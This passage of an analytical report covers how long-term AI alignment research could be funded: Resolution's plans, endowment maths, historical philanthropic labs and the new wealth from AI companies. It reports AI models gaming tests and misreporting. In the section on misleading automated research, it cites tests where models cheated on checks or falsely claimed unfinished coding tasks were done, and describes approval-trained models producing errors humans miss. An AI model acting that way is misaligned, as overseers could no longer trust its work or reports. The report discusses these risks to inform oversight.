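Resolution's plan reflects the more pessimistic view of access. Resolution expects restrictions on the best models, which is why it wants strong security, and it also wants enough money to buy its own computing. If the plan works, researchers with an unpopular theory could take it to at least one organization whose leaders believe in it. A theorist at a small nonprofit without that money or access has to hope that someone else will want to use the notes.

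### When a convincing result is wrong

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed warning about this. It argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to deceive anyone. Resolution founders Irving and Pfau are two of the paper's four authors, and they wrote it while still at the institute.

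They imagine a chain in which each generation of AI helps to study the next. At each step someone must estimate how likely it is that the next system is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. Many of the tasks involved have clear answers, such as whether a proof is valid, but human judgement is often wrong in consistent ways on those that don't, such as how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about behaviour in the world. A model trained to win human approval on such unclear questions will learn to produce the errors that people fail to notice. It may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, and it can produce more papers than anyone can carefully read.

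Current models already give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own tests on impossible programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the checks 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of attempts. People can catch this fairly easily today because anyone can run the program, but it would be harder to catch in an essay on what an experiment implies.

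Correct papers can also mislead if people combine their results badly. Suppose AI models write ten papers that each find the next system safe, and each paper has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that they fail together is at least 10 percent. Another hundred papers from the same model would not lower that chance. Separate human teams share assumptions as well, but copies of one model share their training and all the blind spots that come from it.

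Researchers in most sciences can recover from errors of judgement because later experiments expose them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving contrasted alignment with ordinary AI development. A company that makes a mistake in training for ability gets a weak model, notices, and tries again, but it may not get a second attempt if it makes a mistake in aligning a superintelligent system.

Emphasising theory helps with part of this. A computer can check whether a proof follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit a real AI system, and a false sense of safety would come from assumptions that don't fit. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI to judge this. One is to train it on similar questions with known answers and hope the skill carries over. The other is scalable oversight, which is one of the problems Resolution wants automation to help solve. Existing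 oversight methods also lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Resolution cites their paper and says it is not confident automation will work in time.

Bowkis and colleagues write that as automation advances, human researchers will come to resemble a funding body that judges the results of a grant. Alignment funders have found this hard to do. Even after a long review of MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy was unsure of the value of MIRI's research. Resolution's senior staff will know their subjects better than a grant-maker can, but they may have to judge a hundred research agendas at once. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest having AI condense a large body of work into a few results that people can check thoroughly. They also suggest trials in which one team has AI hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them. If the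 second team usually failed, a funder would know not to count on automation to replace years of human work.

### Money for a fast future and a slow one

Coefficient Giving plans for both short and longer AI timelines. In 2025 Claire Zabel, a long-standing staff member, set up a team to work out what Coefficient should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Coefficient's other AI teams each cover a subject, such as technical safety or policy, and choose grants that make sense across a range of dates. The September post describes this division of staff but not how much money goes to each side, so outsiders cannot tell how heavily Coefficient is betting on short timelines.

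Resolution fits either approach. If superintelligence is three years away, spending $160 million quickly is sensible, and money left over in 2030 might be useless. If it is fifteen years away, Resolution will have assembled a rare group of theorists and may run short of money just as the group's slower ideas start to work. Hughes's biologists also needed more than three years to outperform their peers.

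A modest reserve would cover part of the slow case. If Resolution set aside $25 million, about 16 percent of the grant, it could pay 20 researchers for nearly three years after the rest of the grant ran out, at $450,000 each per year and with no spending on computing. In a fast future, the reserve would leave less money for computing, though Irving himself expects additional computing to bring diminishing returns. In a slow future, it could let the research areas that need the most time continue while Resolution looked for another funder.

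## Could endowments or new AI fortunes provide steadier money?

A $25 million reserve might fund part of Resolution during a gap between donors. To prevent such gaps entirely, a donor would have to give Resolution an endowment, which is capital invested so that the returns pay an institution's costs indefinitely. Many universities and museums have endowments, but no alignment nonprofit appears to have one large enough to cover its costs.

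### The price of a secure laboratory

Take a laboratory that spends $50 million a year, roughly what Resolution may soon need, and assume that its spending stays constant after inflation. If S is its yearly spending and w the share of the endowment that it spends each year, it needs an endowment of

E = S / w

which is $1 billion at a spending rate of 5 percent and $1.25 billion at 4 percent. The safe rate depends on what the investments earn after inflation. A laboratory that started with $1 billion and earned 4 percent would slowly eat into its capital and run out after about 41 years, though few people who work on alignment would mind that very much.

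A limited period costs much less. To cover n years of spending at a real return of r, the laboratory needs

P = S × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

For ten years at 4 percent, that is $50 million × 8.11, or about $406 million, if the laboratory draws its money at the end of each year. If it draws the money at the start of each year, the sum rises to $422 million.

| Years of security | Capital needed at a 4% real return | At a 2% real return |
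|---|---|---|
| 5 | $223 million | $236 million |
| 10 | $406 million | $449 million |
| 20 | $680 million | $818 million |
| Indefinite | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |

A ten-year fund can afford cautious investments, since halving the return adds only $43 million to its cost. It should probably choose them, because if the laboratory put all $406 million into shares and the market fell by 30 percent in the first month, the remaining money would last about six and a half years.

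These sums are much larger than a three-year grant. But for a donor who could earn 4 percent on the money, giving $406 million now costs no more than giving $50 million a year for ten years, though the donor gives up the right to stop.

A donor could also guarantee funding for researchers and let ordinary grants pay for computing. Twenty researchers at $450,000 each cost $9 million a year, which would take $225 million to endow at 4 percent, or $73 million to cover for ten years. Bell's scientists worked on similar terms, with steady salaries but equipment they had to argue for every year.

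### Why donors keep their capital

Suppose the donor decides after four years that the laboratory's main theory is wrong. A ten-year fund would still hold about $262 million, which could have paid for better work elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's disappointment with its early technical grants shows how easily this can happen. But researchers who know the donor can leave at any time have a reason to avoid ideas that may look wrong after four years. Berger seems aware of this danger. In his March 2026 letter, published by Coefficient Giving, he warned against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". One compromise is to let an outside scientific panel decide at the halfway point whether to release the rest of the money, so that a change in the donor's taste can't end the work.

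An endowed institution may also outlive its purpose or abandon it. MIRI, for example, gave up agent foundations while it still had plenty of money. Secure money lets an institution's leaders pursue what they want, which may not be what the donor meant to fund. A donor can require the institution to spend everything by a certain date, or to hand the remainder to another research group if it gives up research. Stricter conditions do more to keep the money on the intended topic, but they make the endowment more like a very long project grant.

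Donors who expect transformative AI soon have a stronger objection to endowments. If it arrives in three years, a laboratory with a $1.25 billion endowment will have spent $150 million and still have its capital. That capital could have funded nine such laboratories for that time, if nine competent groups existed. Good Ventures is already eager to give faster, according to Berger's letter.

The prospect of new donors also encourages existing donors to give sooner. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, expected to do so. He reasoned that a dollar does more good this year if a lot of money will reach the same charities next year.

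The condition about nine competent groups matters, though. Coefficient itself complains that there are too few people to find and run good projects. When a donor has more money than the field can use well this year, putting some of it into an endowment sacrifices little research. The donor could also let the endowment's trustees spend the capital quickly if AI advances fast. A donor who expects short timelines would then lose much less by endowing a laboratory if they turned out to be right, and would still have the laboratory if they turned out to be wrong.

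### Cheaper promises

A funder can let a laboratory plan further ahead without giving it ten years of money up front. If the funder each year adds another year to a three-year grant, it will at any time have promised this laboratory between $100 million and $150 million that it hasn't yet paid. That is a quarter to a little over a third of what the ten-year fund would tie up, and the laboratory always has at least two years' notice before its funding ends.

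A guaranteed exit year costs $50 million, but only if the funder leaves. If the funder stops funding one grantee in five at the end of a three-year grant, the guarantee adds an average of $10 million to the cost of each $150 million grant. For about 7 percent more money, directors could keep promising new staff a full year of work.

Pooled funds spread the risk of a donor leaving. Suppose each of five donors pays a fifth of a laboratory's budget and has a 20 percent chance of quitting at the next renewal. If they decide independently, the laboratory has about a 6 percent chance of losing three or more of them. With a single donor, it would have a 20 percent chance of losing its whole budget. The 6 percent estimate doesn't hold if all five donors follow one adviser or hold the same shares, because their decisions are then no longer independent. Pools also suit donors who don't want their own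 staff. Anna McKelvey, whose husband co-founded the payment company Square, gives mainly through pools because she doesn't have to compete for experts, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*.

None of these arrangements guarantees an eight-year project, but Bell's yearly budgets didn't either.

### Three older experiments

Philanthropists have paid for long research before, in quite different ways.

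| | What it funded | For how long | Who chose the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study | Permanent posts for scholars, many of them theorists, and shorter visits | Since 1930 | The professors |
| Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Biologists at universities and, since 2006, in a laboratory of its own | On a large scale since the mid-1980s | The scientists, once the institute had selected them |
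| Rockefeller Foundation's programme in molecular biology | University laboratories that applied physics and chemistry to living things | Early 1930s to late 1950s | A programme officer chose the field and the people, who chose the experiments |

Louis Bamberger and his sister, Caroline Bamberger Fuld, sold their department store shortly before the 1929 crash and gave $5 million to start the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its professors did not have to teach or renew grants. This freedom let Einstein spend his last two decades there on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Richard Feynman, a student in Princeton in the institute's early years, later wrote that some of its great minds had run out of ideas because they had no students or experimenters to provoke them. The endowment was also best suited to cheap research. When John von Neumann built a computer at the institute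 after the war, the US government paid most of the cost. An alignment laboratory that mostly needs mathematicians could copy this model far more easily than one that needs large amounts of computing.

Howard Hughes founded his medical institute in 1953 and gave it all the shares of his defence company, Hughes Aircraft. For three decades the institute did little compared with its wealth. After his death, a court appointed new trustees, who sold the company to General Motors in 1985 for about $5 billion. The sale gave the institute a large, diversified endowment that could pay for the generous appointments economists later studied. In 2006 it opened a laboratory in Virginia, now called Janelia, whose planners took Bell Labs as one of their models. Group leaders there don't depend on outside grants. So philanthropy has built something close to Bell's research departments, but with an endowment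 now worth more than $20 billion.

The Rockefeller Foundation never gave its biologists that kind of security. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran its natural sciences division from 1932, made grants for limited periods and kept renewing the ones he believed in. From 1939 the foundation helped pay for Max Perutz's attempt to work out the structure of haemoglobin. Perutz needed about twenty years, and by then the British government had taken over most of the cost. Weaver stayed for 27 years, so his grantees could rely on one person's judgement for much longer than any grant lasted. Coefficient's technical grantees did not have that continuity when their programme changed hands in 2024.

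People remember these three because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a comparable list of endowed institutes that achieved little. Still, Weaver's programme suggests that short grants can support long research if the funder keeps its staff and its interest in the subject. An alignment funder could commit to this now at almost no cost, but it would take twenty years to find out whether it had kept that commitment.

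### The promised money, as of December 2026

In September 2026, Berger told Smith that AI wealth might add "something in the ballpark of $40-ish billion dollars a year" to American philanthropy. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all US giving. The figure covers giving to all causes, from malaria to the arts.

Berger was working from a model by Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Ransohoff estimated that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of philanthropic assets, counting the OpenAI Foundation's stake, the Anthropic founders' pledges and Anthropic's programme for matching its employees' gifts. If donors gave away 10 percent of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*,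 published by Spear's, reports that her range runs up to $100 billion a year and cites an estimate by The Economist of $430 billion in assets.

Giving away 10 percent of assets a year is at least twice what a permanent endowment could afford. At a 4 percent real return and with no new wealth coming in, both the assets and the yearly gifts would shrink by about half in ten years. The projected giving is therefore a large wave of spending, which is what many AI donors say they want. Putting a small part of it into endowments would be enough to change alignment research. One $1.25 billion endowment would take about 3 percent of a single year's $40 billion.

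Both listings were supposed to happen in 2026, but only Anthropic's did. Ten days after Berger's interview appeared, OpenAI had already ruled out that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By December it was aiming for the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also cut the amount it hoped to raise from private investors from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

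| Source | Approximate value | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the listing price | Company listed; most of the intended causes unknown |
| Anthropic employees' gifts and the company's matching shares | Unknown | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | $75 billion at the listing price | Announced in October, subject to stockholders' approval |
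| OpenAI Foundation, about a quarter of OpenAI | $167 billion in a tax filing | Already making grants; OpenAI still unlisted |

The value of the founders' pledge has changed quickly. Transformer put it at $37.8 billion, using Anthropic's February 2026 valuation. At the November listing it was worth $112 billion, KSL reported. By December 1 Anthropic's market value had fallen from $1.5 trillion to about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which lowers the pledge to about $105 billion. That small fall in the share price reduced the pledge by more than seven times what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

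The Public Benefit Fund may do little for outside alignment research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups, and gives the effect of AI on jobs as its main example. It says safety and interpretability research also has commercial value and so belongs inside the company. The board can raise the fund's share by 2 percentage points each time the company's value grows by half above a baseline. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not disclosed that baseline or how it would govern the fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The same report put the company's total charitable commitments at roughly 20 percent of its shares.

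*OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) takes its figure from a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. Most of the $167 billion is the foundation's stake in OpenAI. Ransohoff valued that stake at about $220 billion in May, and a 26 percent holding would be worth $325 billion at the valuation OpenAI was seeking in December. Nobody can check these figures against a market price until OpenAI goes public.

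The foundation's plans are broad. The OpenAI Foundation says one of its three initial programmes, AI resilience, supports "practical technical solutions" to the risks of AI. The others include research on curing diseases. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reported that in May the foundation set aside $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and that neither the foundation nor Anthropic had yet published detailed plans for their largest funds. In October the foundation gave $50 million to 163 community groups, or about $307,000 each on average. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes these grants as unrestricted, so the foundation is willing to leave decisions to its grantees. It has not yet publicly promised comparable support to an alignment laboratory.

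Professional donor advisers disagree about how much money will come. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the introduction to a public discussion with Berger in July, predicts that money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) expects a much smaller change, and compares the excitement to earlier enthusiasm about the Giving Pledge and donor-advised funds. Ben Morton Wright, another consultant, told Spear's that he wasn't seeing hard evidence of billions going to big problems. A director can reasonably spend a few days getting to know Anthropic employees, but it would be reckless to hire ten people because those employees might give money later.

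### When the donors' shares fall

TNW said independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning the money for checking AI companies would rise and fall with those companies' share prices. Suppose donors whose wealth is in AI shares pay 60 percent of the $50 million laboratory's budget and always give the same fraction of their wealth. If AI shares halve, the budget drops to $35 million.

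Older donors might not fill the gap. Exame reported that the worries about AI spending that weighed on Anthropic's listing had also hit the shares of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Good Ventures, whose fortune began with Meta, already went through a similar fall in share prices in 2022.

Funding that rises and falls with AI companies' share prices suits six-month research projects fairly well, but it suits ten-year projects badly. AI companies should be worth most when powerful AI seems close, which is also when safety research is most urgent, and a slump may mean that progress has slowed and the work can wait. But slower progress would also give a difficult theory time to succeed, and donors would then have the least money to pay for it. Share prices can also collapse because of debt or interest rates while AI research carries on.

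AI donors can weaken the link by selling part of their holdings and diversifying once they are allowed to. The Hughes institute became a dependable funder after its trustees replaced their holding in one company with a wide range of investments. The OpenAI Foundation has a harder choice, because selling a large part of its stake might weaken its control over the company it is meant to keep to its mission.

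A funder that keeps its shares can at least smooth its grants by paying out a fixed fraction of its average wealth over the past three years. If its wealth halves and stays there, its giving falls 17 percent below the old level in the first year, 33 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. The eventual cut is as large as it would be without averaging, but grantees have two years to prepare for it.

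### Who pays for bad news about an AI company?

An AI company's shareholders have a reason to dislike research that shows its systems are dangerous. A pledge to give the shares away removes only part of this conflict, because even an unselfish founder would have a reason to hope that a finding that reduced the value of the gift was wrong. At the listing price, the seven Anthropic founders intended to give away $112 billion and keep $28 billion. If a damaging finding took 10 percent off the share price, they would have $11.2 billion less to give to the causes they care about and $2.8 billion less for themselves.

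This can matter even if donors never interfere. A laboratory that hopes for Anthropic money may choose to study something else or word its results gently, and nobody outside would know. The social ties are also close. Transformer notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer also discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient, which shows how hard it is to find anyone in this small field without a connection. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less personal stake than others in the rivalry between the AI companies. Moving Tuna and Moskovitz's Anthropic shares into a nonprofit supports that claim. KSL reported that Berger also doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in distributing the new money.

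The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's new fund have a more direct conflict of interest. The foundation controls OpenAI and gets most of its wealth from it. Anthropic will own its fund outright, so it could in principle decide how much to give to its critics.

A laboratory could reduce both the conflict and the volatility by asking AI donors for irrevocable cash gifts, years in advance. A donor who has already handed over a ten-year fund can't punish the laboratory for an unwelcome paper by withdrawing the money. If the laboratory invests the fund in government bonds, its income also no longer depends on the AI companies' success. However, such a gift requires donors to give up control that most of them keep.

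### From monopoly to foundation

The earlier fortunes in this report also came from dominant companies. Rockefeller's came from Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court broke up as a monopoly in 1911. Schmidt's came from Google, which a federal judge ruled in 2024 had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Moskovitz's came from Facebook, now Meta. A judge ruled in 2025 that Meta did not hold an illegal monopoly in social networking, but the company has been highly profitable and hard to compete with. Philanthropy may therefore pass some monopoly rent on to researchers indirectly.

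This money comes more directly from profits than Bell's did. AT&T charged customers for its research through their telephone bills, whereas a share in Google or Meta is a claim on the company's profits. A donor who owns shares receives their value whether or not the company would have paid for the research.

The AI fortunes don't rest on such profits yet. Exame reports that in its most recent quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, and Anthropic one of $567 million, including the cost of shares paid to staff. Their valuations reflect the profits investors expect them to earn. If rivals compete those profits away, customers will get cheaper AI and the new foundations will have much less to give.
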